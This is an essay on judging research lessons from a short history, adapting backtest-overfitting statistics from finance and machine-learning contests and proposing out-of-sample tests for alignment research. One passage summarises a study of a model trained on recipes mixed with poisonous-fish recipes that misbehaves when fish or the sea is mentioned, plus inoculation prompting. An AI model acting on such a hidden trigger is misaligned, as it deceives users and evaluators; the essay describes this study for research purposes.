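#### When it only feels as if it works

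A historical detail is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose one person thinks MIRI failed because its theory was too abstract, and another thinks it failed because it was badly organised. Slow progress, unfinished papers and discouraged staff would be about equally likely either way, so even a hundred pages about them should barely change the odds. A single detail nine times as likely under one explanation as under the other would raise a person's confidence in the first from 50% to 90%. By contrast, if each independent case doubles the odds in favour of a lesson, twenty ideas that count as only two independent cases would raise confidence in it from 50% to 80%.

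*“Free lessons” in aviation safety* warns of another problem, the desire to find a single cause and someone to blame. People studying a failed institute will feel that desire too, particularly if they worked there or competed with it for money.

As with the steam engine, people can draw different lessons from the same life story. In the debate over Wentworth's essay, one participant argued that researchers must be willing to stay confused for a long time, because Einstein spent about ten years on his theory. Another thought Einstein might have gone faster with better collaboration. Neither could check which details of his life had mattered.

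Imagined histories have a similar weakness. A researcher who writes twenty versions of the past decade in which MIRI had more money, or OpenAI never released ChatGPT, may notice possibilities they had missed. But all twenty depend on the same person's beliefs about what causes what, so their outcomes are highly correlated, and a mistake in those beliefs will affect them all.

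## Correcting for the number of lessons tried

A researcher with a few independent episodes can try any number of lessons on them. If "experiments beat theory" fits badly, they can try "simple methods beat complicated ones", then leave out projects that ended early, and continue until something fits. The lesson that fits best will look good even if every lesson they tried is worthless. People who design trading strategies face the same problem on a much larger scale, because a computer can test millions of strategies on the same price records. Some of them have calculated how much a search of a given size can mislead.

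### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

A trading backtest starts with an exact rule. One popular rule is to own a share whenever its average price over a short recent period, such as 10 days, is above its average over a longer one, such as 50 days. A computer applies the rule to old prices and adds up the profits and losses from the resulting trades. The person running the backtest can then change 10 to 12, or 50 to 60, and try again.

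Traders often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess returns

The excess return is what the strategy earns above a risk-free investment such as government debt, and the standard deviation measures how much that return varies. A strategy that beats government debt by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

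A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck will push the measured ratio above or below that. With one year of data, the measured ratio has a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly one worthless strategy in six will score above 1. Someone who tests ten strategies and keeps the best has ten chances at such a score instead of one, and discards the poor results that would have shown how much luck was involved. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that the best of ten worthless strategies will average a ratio of 1.57 for that year, even though its expected ratio in later years is still zero.

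Even a simple strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions to try, and if their results are independent, the best will average more than 2.6 over a year.

Bailey and colleagues showed how convincing such a result can look by searching for a profitable monthly pattern in about four years of randomly generated daily prices, which contained no real pattern. They varied which day of the month to start, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A statistical test that didn't account for the other combinations gave less than a 1% chance that the strategy's true ratio was below zero.

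They also describe a fraud that works the same way. An investment manager emails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings.

Researchers can end up in the position of those ten people without anyone cheating. If a thousand people hold different views about what makes research succeed, a few will have excellent records by luck, and others will seek out their advice.

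### How much history a search needs

Luck matters less in a longer backtest. Over *y* years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √*y*, so four years of data halve the effect of luck compared with one year. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length. This is the number of years at which the best of *N* independent, worthless strategies will on average reach a Sharpe ratio of *R*:

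minimum backtest length ≈ (*M* ÷ *R*)²

Here *M* is the average ratio of the best strategy over a single year, which is approximately

*M* ≈ (1 − γ) × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

The constant γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. *Z*⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability *p*.

For 45 strategies, the two *Z*⁻¹ values are about 2.01 and 2.40, so *M* is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Squaring *M* gives the length of data for a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is about five years. Someone with five years of data who tries 45 worthless strategies should expect the best to have a ratio of about 1. With two years of data, seven worthless strategies are enough to expect the same ratio.

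A simpler formula, 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *R*², gives an upper bound on the required length. For 45 strategies the bound is 7.6 years, well above the five years from the fuller formula. But the simpler formula shows how slowly the required length grows, since squaring the number of strategies only doubles the bound.

With less data than this minimum, luck alone will on average produce a best ratio above the target, but a longer backtest can still be overfitted. The calculation also treats the strategies as independent. Forty-five slight variations on one strategy need less data than 45 unrelated ones because they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky result.

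### Worthless lessons with good records

The same reasoning applies to lessons about research. Suppose a researcher checks whether a lesson would have given good advice in each of ten independent episodes. A worthless lesson is right half the time, so all 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely. One sequence has no mistakes and ten have exactly one, so the probability that the lesson is right at least nine times is 11/1024, or about 1.1%.

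A record of nine out of ten is impressive if the researcher chose the lesson in advance. But if they tried 50 independent lessons that were no better than coin flips, the chance that at least one was right nine or more times out of ten is 1 − (1013/1024)⁵⁰, or 42%.

| Independent worthless lessons tried | Chance that at least one is right on 9 or more of 10 episodes | Episodes needed to keep the chance of a perfect record below 5% |
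|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 8 |
| 50 | 42% | 10 |
| 200 | 88% | 12 |

The last column is roughly equivalent to the minimum backtest length. Each extra episode halves the chance that a worthless lesson will have a perfect record, so a researcher who tries twice as many lessons needs only one more episode to compensate. With 20 independent episodes, someone could try 50,000 lessons and still have less than a 5% chance of finding a worthless one that was right every time.

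But twenty correlated ideas may provide only two effective episodes, too few for even a lesson chosen in advance to meet the 5% standard. If the researcher tries three independent worthless lessons, there is a 58% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, so a history this short can hardly support any search among lessons.

Researchers can also try many versions of a lesson without noticing. Someone who considers three definitions of "empirical work", four grading questions and two grading dates has 24 versions to choose from. Most will agree on most episodes, so they count as fewer than 24 independent lessons. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent strategies from how correlated their results are, but that takes far more data than a handful of episodes provides. A researcher can at least report all 24 versions and say that they overlap.

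### Testing the search as well as the winner

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons not to rely on choosing a strategy on half of the data and checking it on the other half. Each half may be too short to show anything, and a different division could give a different result. People who try one strategy after another on the second half will eventually find one that passes by luck.

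The researcher may also know what happened in the second half. The Economist (2015) gives the example of someone who designs a strategy that happens to avoid bank shares in 2007 and 2008, during the financial crisis. An alignment researcher who sets aside the years after 2020 as a test has the same problem, because they already know that language models took off.

Bailey and colleagues' alternative is to divide the data in many different ways and see how often the winner on one half does badly on the other. Their method has six steps:

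1. Make a table with a column for every strategy tried, including the rejected ones, and a row for each period, such as a day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the periods within each block in order.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give six ways, and 16 blocks give 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the strategy that did best on the chosen blocks.
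5. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
6. Count how often it ranks below the median, meaning in the worse half of the strategies.

The share of splits in which this happens is the probability of backtest overfitting. If it is close to zero, strategies that win on one half usually do well on the other. The probability will be about 50% if picking the winner is no better than picking at random.

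In Bailey and colleagues' demonstration with random prices, the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real monthly effect to a random series and repeated the search. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, only a little higher than the 1.27 from pure luck, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The method distinguished the two cases much better than the Sharpe ratio did. However, the 5% limit they mention as customary would have rejected the real effect as well.

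More data helps the method pick out a good strategy. In another simulation, they placed one strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 among 99 worthless ones, and estimated the probability of overfitting at between 70% and 80%. Doubling the length of the data cut the estimate to between 40% and 50%. Adding another hundred worthless strategies raised it slightly.

#### Three lessons and two eras

For example, suppose a researcher scores three research lessons from 0 to 10 on how useful their advice would have been in each of four episodes. The first two come from before a paradigm shift and the last two from after it.

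| Lesson | Episode 1 (before) | Episode 2 (before) | Episode 3 (after) | Episode 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The researcher picks the lesson with the highest total on two episodes and checks it on the other two. There are six ways to do this:

| Episodes used to choose | Winner and its total | Totals on the other two episodes | Winner's place |
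|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 17 | A 4, B 16, C 12 | Last |
| 3 and 4 | B, 16 | A 17, B 5, C 12 | Last |
| 1 and 3 | C, 12 | A 10, B 11, C 12 | First |
| 1 and 4 | C, 12 | A 10, B 11, C 12 | First |
| 2 and 3 | C, 12 | A 11, B 10, C 12 | First |
| 2 and 4 | C, 12 | A 11, B 10, C 12 | First |

The winner comes last in two of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 33%. Both failures happen when the researcher chooses a lesson using only one era, while the four successful splits all draw on examples from both. The 33% figure therefore understates the risk for researchers living through the first era, because they have only that era's episodes to choose from.

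Someone with only the first two episodes would get an even more misleading answer. Lesson A ranks first on both, so it holds up whichever episode is used to choose the lesson and whichever is used to test it. The estimated probability of overfitting is therefore zero, just before a shift that makes A the worst of the three. Bailey and colleagues warn that their method can account for a major change only if the data include it.

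The method has other weaknesses that also apply to lessons. If a researcher leaves out lessons that did badly, the estimate will be wrong. Adding absurd lessons makes the winner look more reliable, because it will easily outrank them. The probability can also be high when all the lessons are about equally good, since the winner on one half will then often rank low on the other even though its advice is still good. A researcher who keeps changing lessons until the estimate falls is overfitting to the estimate itself.

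### How trading strategies did after their backtests

The mathematics shows that overfitting can happen easily. Researchers find out how much it matters in practice by comparing old backtests with what the same strategies earned later.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics that academics had reported as predictors of which shares would do well. Returns were 26% lower than in the original studies between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that earned 10% a year in the original data would, on average, have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%.

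McLean and Pontiff attribute at most the 26% to overfitting, and the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. These estimates are uncertain. In a 2013 draft with 82 predictors, the figures were about 10% and 35%, and the 10% was not statistically different from zero. But both versions suggest that most published predictors reflected something real.

Strategies that companies sell to investors seem to do worse, and sellers have an obvious reason to try many versions and advertise the best. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared backtests with live results for 215 such strategies and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. This isn't directly comparable with McLean and Pontiff's figures, which are for returns.

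*Why and how systematic strategies decay* also finds that published stock-market strategies tend to lose more of their Sharpe ratio when their trading signals take more operations to calculate. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in the size of the fall, which is 5 percentage points larger for each later year. That could mean that researchers are overfitting more, or that investors now copy new strategies faster. In alignment, a lesson with many exceptions deserves similar suspicion to a complicated trading strategy, particularly if someone added each exception to accommodate a case that didn't fit.

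The most direct evidence about the number of trials comes from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading programs. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied how 888 of these programs performed on market data from after they were finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Programs whose users had run more backtests also fell further short of their earlier results. Other differences between users might explain part of this, but it is what overfitting would produce. Wiecki and colleagues could look for this pattern because the website had kept a record of the trials.

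### Evidence that overfitting can be mild

Other researchers think the danger in finance has been exaggerated. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) examined 153 investment factors, which are characteristics, such as a company's size, that may predict returns. It confirmed 82.4%, whereas an earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had confirmed only 35% of the factors it tested.

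They explain the difference step by step. The share rose to 55.6% with a longer sample, some additional factors and slightly different ways of constructing them. Leaving out factors that the original studies had never found significant raised it to 61.3%. It rose to 82.4% when they measured each factor's alpha, the return left after subtracting what an investor would expect from its exposure to the market as a whole. A standard correction for testing many factors lowered the share only to 75.6%.

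Jensen and colleagues prefer a different correction, which brings the figure back to 82.4%. It assumes at first that each factor is worth nothing, then lets the evidence for related factors support one another. Many of the 153 factors are variations on the same few ideas, and Jensen and colleagues group them into 13 themes. If several ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns in many countries, each success makes the others more believable. Trying many variations can then strengthen the evidence, as long as the researcher reports all of them.

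They also argue that lower returns after publication don't show that a finding was false. A measured return usually includes some luck, so we should expect a smaller one later. In their data, factors with higher original returns still tended to earn more later, although returns fell somewhat more than their model predicted.

Two of the three authors worked at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies, so they had a stake in the result. But their factors also did well in data from 93 countries, which is hard to explain by overfitting to American share prices. Alignment researchers can't do a similar check because their field has only one history to study.

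Machine-learning contests provide more evidence that repeated testing can do little harm. On the website Kaggle, contestants submit many entries and see their scores on one set of test data. A separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared results on the two sets in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

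One likely reason is the amount of test data. If 1,000 contest entries guess independently at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will get about 51.6% right. With only ten questions, the best of 50 such entries will get about 84% right on average. Luck can therefore raise the best score far more in a history with ten episodes than in a contest with thousands of test cases, even if the researcher tries fewer rules.

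AI programs can also get high scores by luck when many are tried on a small test set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 people had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles from the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. If each score had come from an unrelated program with a 50% chance of solving each puzzle, the best would have solved about 69 by luck. Real programs resemble one another, so the effect of luck was probably smaller, but the organisers recognised the risk.

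Some Kaggle contests also had large gaps between the two rankings. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) calls M5 Forecasting a classic case. Contestants had to forecast retail sales, and the final ranking depended on a later period than the scores they had been watching. Alignment researchers are closer to this position, because they want lessons for future AI systems and can't assume that those will resemble past ones. Roelofs and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about repeated testing on many similar cases, but much less reassuring about repeated testing on a few cases from a changing field.

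### Where the comparison with finance fails

#### Research has no agreed return

Traders can measure profit in dollars every day, but an alignment project's grade depends on which question the grader asks and when. Even in finance, the choice of measure matters a lot, as Jensen and colleagues found when they switched to alpha. In alignment, a researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can change the verdict on almost any lesson.

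Counting right and wrong answers also ignores how much each one mattered. One lesson might be right about nine minor projects but wrong about the one that changed the field, while another might be right only three times in ten but lead researchers to an idea worth more than all the others together. If a few projects produce most of the value, the second lesson could be much better, but its record would also depend more on luck, because one or two cases would decide how good it looked.

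#### Nobody logs the trials

A trading platform can record every backtest automatically, but nobody keeps a list of the lessons that alignment researchers have considered and dropped. Someone may test only one lesson, but choose it because a colleague recommended it after checking several others against the same history. The colleague's checks still count toward the number of lessons tried, even if the person running the final test doesn't know about them.

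From now on, a researcher can log each lesson before scoring any episodes, recording its exact wording, the question used for grading and the grading date. They can then report every entry, including the lessons they abandoned.

For past searches, researchers can work out how many lessons people would have to have tried for luck to plausibly explain the best one's record. With ten independent episodes, about 65 independent worthless lessons give an even chance that at least one will be right nine or more times. If people in the field have probably considered that many, a record of nine out of ten isn't very impressive.

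#### Reasons can support a lesson before any data

A lesson can have a good argument behind it as well as a good record. For example, Sam Marks's point about needing a baseline would hold even if every past project that tried the simple method first had failed for some other reason.

Such arguments affect how much to believe a record. Suppose a good lesson is right 80% of the time. It then has a 38% chance of being right on at least nine of ten episodes, compared with 1.1% for a worthless lesson, so a record that good multiplies the odds that the lesson is good by about 35. If a strong argument had already given the lesson a 50% chance of being good, the record raises that to 97%. If the lesson came from a long list on which only one in a hundred is good, the same record raises the chance from 1% to 26%.

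This is a serious objection to judging lessons purely by the size of the search, but it only applies when the argument came before the results, because people can easily invent reasons for a pattern they have just found. Bailey and colleagues complain of this in studies of seasonal trading strategies. A researcher who wants credit for an argument should be able to show that someone made it before the outcome was known, or that it would convince a person who had never heard of the cases.

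#### A popular lesson changes the field

When investors learn about a profitable pattern, they buy the shares it favours and push up the price, which leaves less profit for the next buyer. McLean and Pontiff attribute more than half of the total fall in returns to this trading. A strategy based on a real pattern can therefore stop working because too many investors have learned about it.

Something similar could happen in alignment. If everyone comes to believe that experiments beat theory, hundreds of people may compete to run the same obvious experiments while promising theoretical questions go unanswered. The next person to join the field might then do more good as a theorist, even if the lesson was correct when people first adopted it.

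Popularity can also make a lesson look better than it is. Funders who believe in experiments will pay for more of them, attract the best students to them and build tools that make them easier, while theorists struggle to find work. Ten years later, experiments will have produced most of the field's successes. A researcher who counts those successes as evidence for experiments may only be measuring where the money went. Traders get some protection from this mistake because a strategy that attracts too much money usually becomes less profitable. Research fields have no comparable mechanism, so testing a popular lesson requires comparing results for the same amount of money and talent. That comparison is possible only if funders keep paying for some good work that the lesson advises against.

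## Testing a lesson on cases that did not suggest it

A researcher can report every lesson they tried and still be fooled, because the lesson they chose came from the same episodes that support it. That lesson needs to be tested on out-of-sample cases, meaning cases that played no part in forming or choosing it. Alignment researchers can get such cases from four places.

| Source of new cases | Cost | Speed | Typical flaw |
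|---|---|---|---|
| Past alignment ideas set aside in advance | About two hours of tracing per idea | Days | The reader already knows how things turned out |
| Other scientific fields | Weeks of reading per field | Weeks | The choice of field can decide the answer |
| Dated predictions about current work | Minutes per prediction | Months or years | Too few predictions, or vague ones |
| Research by AI agents | A few dollars for a small experiment, hundreds for a long run | Minutes to days | Most of the problems have a score, and the runs resemble one another |

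### Past ideas set aside in advance

A researcher can draw twenty ideas from a dated list and form a lesson from ten of them without looking at the other ten. Once the wording of the lesson is final, they use it to write down what they would have advised in each of the other ten cases, and only then look up the outcomes.

Retrospectives of the field easily spoil this test. Suppose that while forming the lesson, the researcher reads a retrospective of the last decade that reveals how six of the ten unopened ideas turned out. They then word the lesson to fit those six, perhaps without noticing. Even a worthless lesson will then be right about those six and, on average, two of the other four. Its chance of scoring at least eight out of ten rises from about 5% to 69%.

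If a researcher takes the lesson from the essay, the other four cases may not be independent tests of it either, because the essay's writer probably knew most of their outcomes. Those cases helped shape the lesson, even if the researcher has never looked them up.

Wen and colleagues took several precautions against this, besides leaving the results out of their descriptions. Their system could search only papers published before June 2024, so it couldn't look up how the newer ideas had done. They also asked the human specialists whether they had already read about the ideas, and dropped three of the 225 answers because they came from people who knew both ideas. Finally, they tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already carried out, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

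A researcher working alone can ask a colleague to withhold the outcomes of the test cases. The researcher can then mark every idea they recognise and report the results for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. Unpublished projects from other people's files are especially useful. If the researcher changes the lesson after seeing the results, they need to test the new version on new cases.

#### Guessing the experiments missing from a paper

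A reader can also set aside part of a single paper. In a 2026 experiment, an AI model reduced each of four alignment papers to its main finding and hid the follow-up experiments. Seven language models then tried to guess the hidden experiments, with four attempts each and up to 64 proposals per attempt. The model that had hidden the experiments also judged the guesses. It counted a guess as correct only if it changed the same thing as the hidden experiment and measured something comparable.

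Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The harder paper was about a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. That model behaved well in standard tests but badly when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The guessing models found two natural follow-ups, including varying the share of poisonous recipes. They missed five experiments on inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training to make the model less likely to show it later.

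The results varied more between papers than between models, so someone who practises on one paper may learn more about how predictable that paper is than about their own taste. Missing an experiment doesn't show poor taste, because a paper includes only what its authors decided to run, and many of the models' other proposals were sensible.

The test for memorised papers, which consisted of asking each model whether it recognised the paper, turned out to be unreliable. Two of the smaller models answered yes for one of the four papers. A commenter pointed out that one of those models was released about two months before that paper, so its answer was probably false.

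The experimenter then asked the models to name each paper's authors. Three named four of the fish paper's five authors, probably because most of that team had written a famous earlier paper on a related subject. The commenter thought a better test would be to give a model the title and authors, ask for everything it remembered, and compare its answer with guesses from a model trained too early to have seen the paper. The commenter doubted that any of the models had memorised the papers, and worried more about the small samples.

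People can use the same check. Before judging a past idea, a reader can write down everything they remember about it, and a newcomer can guess at it from the title alone. If the reader knows much more than the newcomer guessed, the case is probably spoiled as a test.

### Other scientific fields

Other sciences have long histories, and few of their results depended on language models. A researcher could therefore test the lesson "experiments beat theory" on physics or biology, but the choice of field may determine the answer before they look at any cases.

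In a forum discussion about the value of experiments, a participant speaking for MIRI said that MIRI was more impressed than most alignment researchers by the record of "inside-view" reasoning in science, which means predicting what will happen from a detailed understanding of how something works rather than from trends or similar cases. The participant suspected that other researchers were more influenced by the history of AI, where many people had looked for a deep understanding of intelligence and failed.

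Suppose that theory-led programmes succeeded 30% of the time in other sciences and 5% of the time in AI. A funder who compares alignment with other sciences will think theory six times as promising as a funder who compares it with AI, though neither has examined a single alignment project. Averaging the two rates gives 17.5%, but weighting them equally is as much a choice as picking one of them.

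Both comparisons have problems. The record of science has survivorship bias, because its great theoretical successes are much better known than its failed theories. AI theorists may have failed because they couldn't test their ideas. The other participant, a machine-learning researcher, argued that insights come much more easily once people have the computing power to try many things, and cited Francis Crick's account of X-ray crystallography in support. If that is right, early AI theory did poorly partly because computers were slow.

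More AI history wouldn't settle the dispute. The participant speaking for MIRI said the institute gave relatively little weight to patterns that had held in AI from 1990 to 2020, because it expected human-level AI to be a peculiar kind of system, not just a stronger version of existing ones.

A researcher can limit this problem by choosing which fields to compare before looking at their outcomes. They might start with the features of alignment that matter to the lesson, such as how easily people can repeat experiments and how quickly failures show up. They would then list the fields that share those features, including the dull ones, and report the result for each. If the lesson holds in some fields and fails in others, the differences between those fields may show what it depends on, but that would be a new lesson that needs its own test.

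### Dated predictions about current work

Predictions are much harder to spoil, as long as the forecaster has no inside information, because nobody has published the outcome yet. Someone testing "simple methods beat complicated ones" could write:

- **Claim:** Of two named methods for catching AI agents that break rules, the simpler will catch more.
- **Date:** 1 October 2027.
- **Grading rule:** Use the first comparison that an independent group publishes by that date, with both methods set to raise false alarms equally often. A gap of less than three percentage points is a tie. If nobody publishes a comparison, the prediction is void.
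- **Probability:** 70% using the lesson, and 55% without it.

The grading rule needs the most care. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. Before each experiment ran, the model that proposed it set a threshold for the result. Four of the experiments tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers thought that all four results supported the idea. But only three of the experiments passed. Their threshold was a difference of five percentage points, while the threshold for the one that failed was eight.

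Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. The reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed. A researcher should therefore record how large the difference was as well as whether the experiment passed.

Both sides should also agree beforehand that the outcome matters, because otherwise it can change one side's mind but can't settle the dispute. In the discussion about MIRI, the machine-learning researcher had once wrongly predicted that larger models would cope worse with unfamiliar inputs. He found the result informative, but someone closer to MIRI's view replied that neither outcome would have told them anything clear about alignment.

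#### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the claim comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, while the 55% forecast scores about 0.20 or 0.30. Across many similar claims, the lesson improves the forecasts if more than 62.5% of them come true.

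A lesson could look useful even if the forecaster would have done just as well without it, so forecasts made with the lesson should be compared with forecasts made without it. The AI models in Kanke's study had an average score of 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 they would have got by always giving the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the proposals, did about as well, so the first model's extra reading had not measurably improved its forecasts.

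#### How many predictions a test needs

Suppose a lesson predicts which of two projects will do better, and a worthless lesson is right half the time. The researcher accepts a 5% chance of passing a worthless lesson, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is right with probability *p*. The number of independent predictions they need is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

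The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a lesson that is right 60% of the time, the numerator is about 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 gives 12.35, and squaring that gives about 153.

| True accuracy of the lesson | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 80% | 15 |

With 37 predictions, the lesson passes if at least 24 are right. Someone who writes one prediction a week will need over eight months to make 37 and almost three years to make 153, and will then have to wait for the last outcomes. Baig and colleagues also had a small sample, the 92 pairs in TASTE, which left each AI model's accuracy uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

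If the predictions are correlated, a researcher needs more of them. By the earlier formula for the effective number of episodes, a correlation of 0.02 raises the number needed from 37 to 140. At a correlation of 0.01, no number of predictions is worth more than 100 independent ones, so a researcher could never reach the equivalent of 153. Predictions about unrelated projects are therefore worth some extra effort to find. A reading group can share the work, but ten people predicting the same outcome still produce only one case.

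### Research by AI agents

AI agents can produce cases much faster. In Kanke's study, half the experiments took 12 minutes or less to implement, and one agent's set of five cost about $15, including the proposals. At that price, 153 experiments would cost less than $500.

Researchers can also use agents to test a lesson, by giving it to some agents and not to others. Chen and colleagues tested whether it helps to have an experienced researcher choose the starting direction. Their agents worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure. For seven of these, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety work contributed 30 ideas. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs from one of these ideas, and in another 30 runs they let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

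This counts against the lesson for problems of that kind, but doesn't show that human ideas are useless. Agents in both groups could read the same survey of earlier research, and those that started from a human idea could abandon it after giving it a fair try. The best agent method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy ones.

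Agents' projects are often too similar to count as separate episodes. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to reduce flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Of their methods for reducing power-seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Testing a lesson on several different failures is therefore more informative than collecting hundreds of methods for fixing one.

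People can also draw false lessons from a large collection of agent projects. The more complicated methods in this study scored higher overall, but this doesn't show that complexity helps, because the agents' methods became both more complicated and more successful as a run went on. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or even reversed.

Other lessons are ready for this kind of test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts direct experiments on eight machine-learning problems, while a separate agent wrote all the code. In the transcripts they reviewed, the most successful humans first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment unchanged, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. One leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A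 researcher could test this lesson by telling half of a group of agents to measure the variation first and giving the other half no such instruction. The best model in the study cost an average of $282 per run, so 40 runs would cost about $11,000.

### Problems that have no score

Many alignment questions have no benchmark. For example, nobody can score whether a theory of agency will still apply to AI far more capable than today's. A lesson that works on problems with a benchmark may not work on questions without one.

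Skill at one problem carries over unevenly to others, even when all of them are scored. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five AI models to predict the effects of 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. The *R*² between its predictions and the actual results was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But its *R*² was 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02 across tasks.

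There is also evidence that lessons can transfer between settings. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 experiment records from nine research settings. Giving AI models knowledge from past experiments in the same setting improved the best result of a series of experiments by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings improved it by 11.6%. All nine settings involved training or running AI models and had measurable results, so these findings support transfer between fairly similar problems.

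Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to an unscored problem by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0 used computing time 1.12 times as efficiently as the best human expert when the scoring method was visible, but only 0.54 times as efficiently when it was hidden. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had known the scoring method, so the 0.54 figure probably understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

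Agents have done worse on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are too few to generalize from, but for now agents seem to produce the fewest useful episodes on open questions, which is where alignment researchers most need them.

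Training on a benchmark of research judgment may not solve this. In a discussion of TASTE, Baig and colleagues distinguished taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. They were unsure how much improvement on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others, because models would probably be much stronger already if such transfer were easy.

Scored problems are therefore a good test of lessons about running experiments, such as measuring random variation first, but a poor test of lessons about which problem to choose, because someone else has already chosen the problem. They are especially bad at testing "experiments beat theory", since an agent gets points for improving a measured result within days and none for an explanation that might help ten years later.

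A researcher can still check how much a lesson depends on having a score by giving the lesson to half of a group of agents and running the test twice, once with the score visible and once with it hidden until the end. If the lesson helps only when agents can see the score, there is little reason to trust it on problems that have none. If it helps just as much when the score is hidden, that is a better sign, although someone still had to know what to measure to write the hidden score. Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure for questions such as whether an AI is scheming against its developers.

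## Stating a lesson at the strength the evidence allows

A lesson that passes its tests can still mislead people who state it too strongly. "Prefer research that can be tested on current models" is a good lesson to audit, because people proposed it before most of the outcomes were known and others disagreed at the time.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They thought that discussing extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation. This preference for problems that can be tested now is still common. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who use simple tools and feedback from stand-in tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

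On the other side, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) argued that a solution must also work on systems far more capable than existing ones. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* defended theory on the grounds that nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system to experiment on. In 2016, MIRI announced that it would move somewhat closer to machine learning, which *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) considered a mistake.

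### Ten ideas from May 2018

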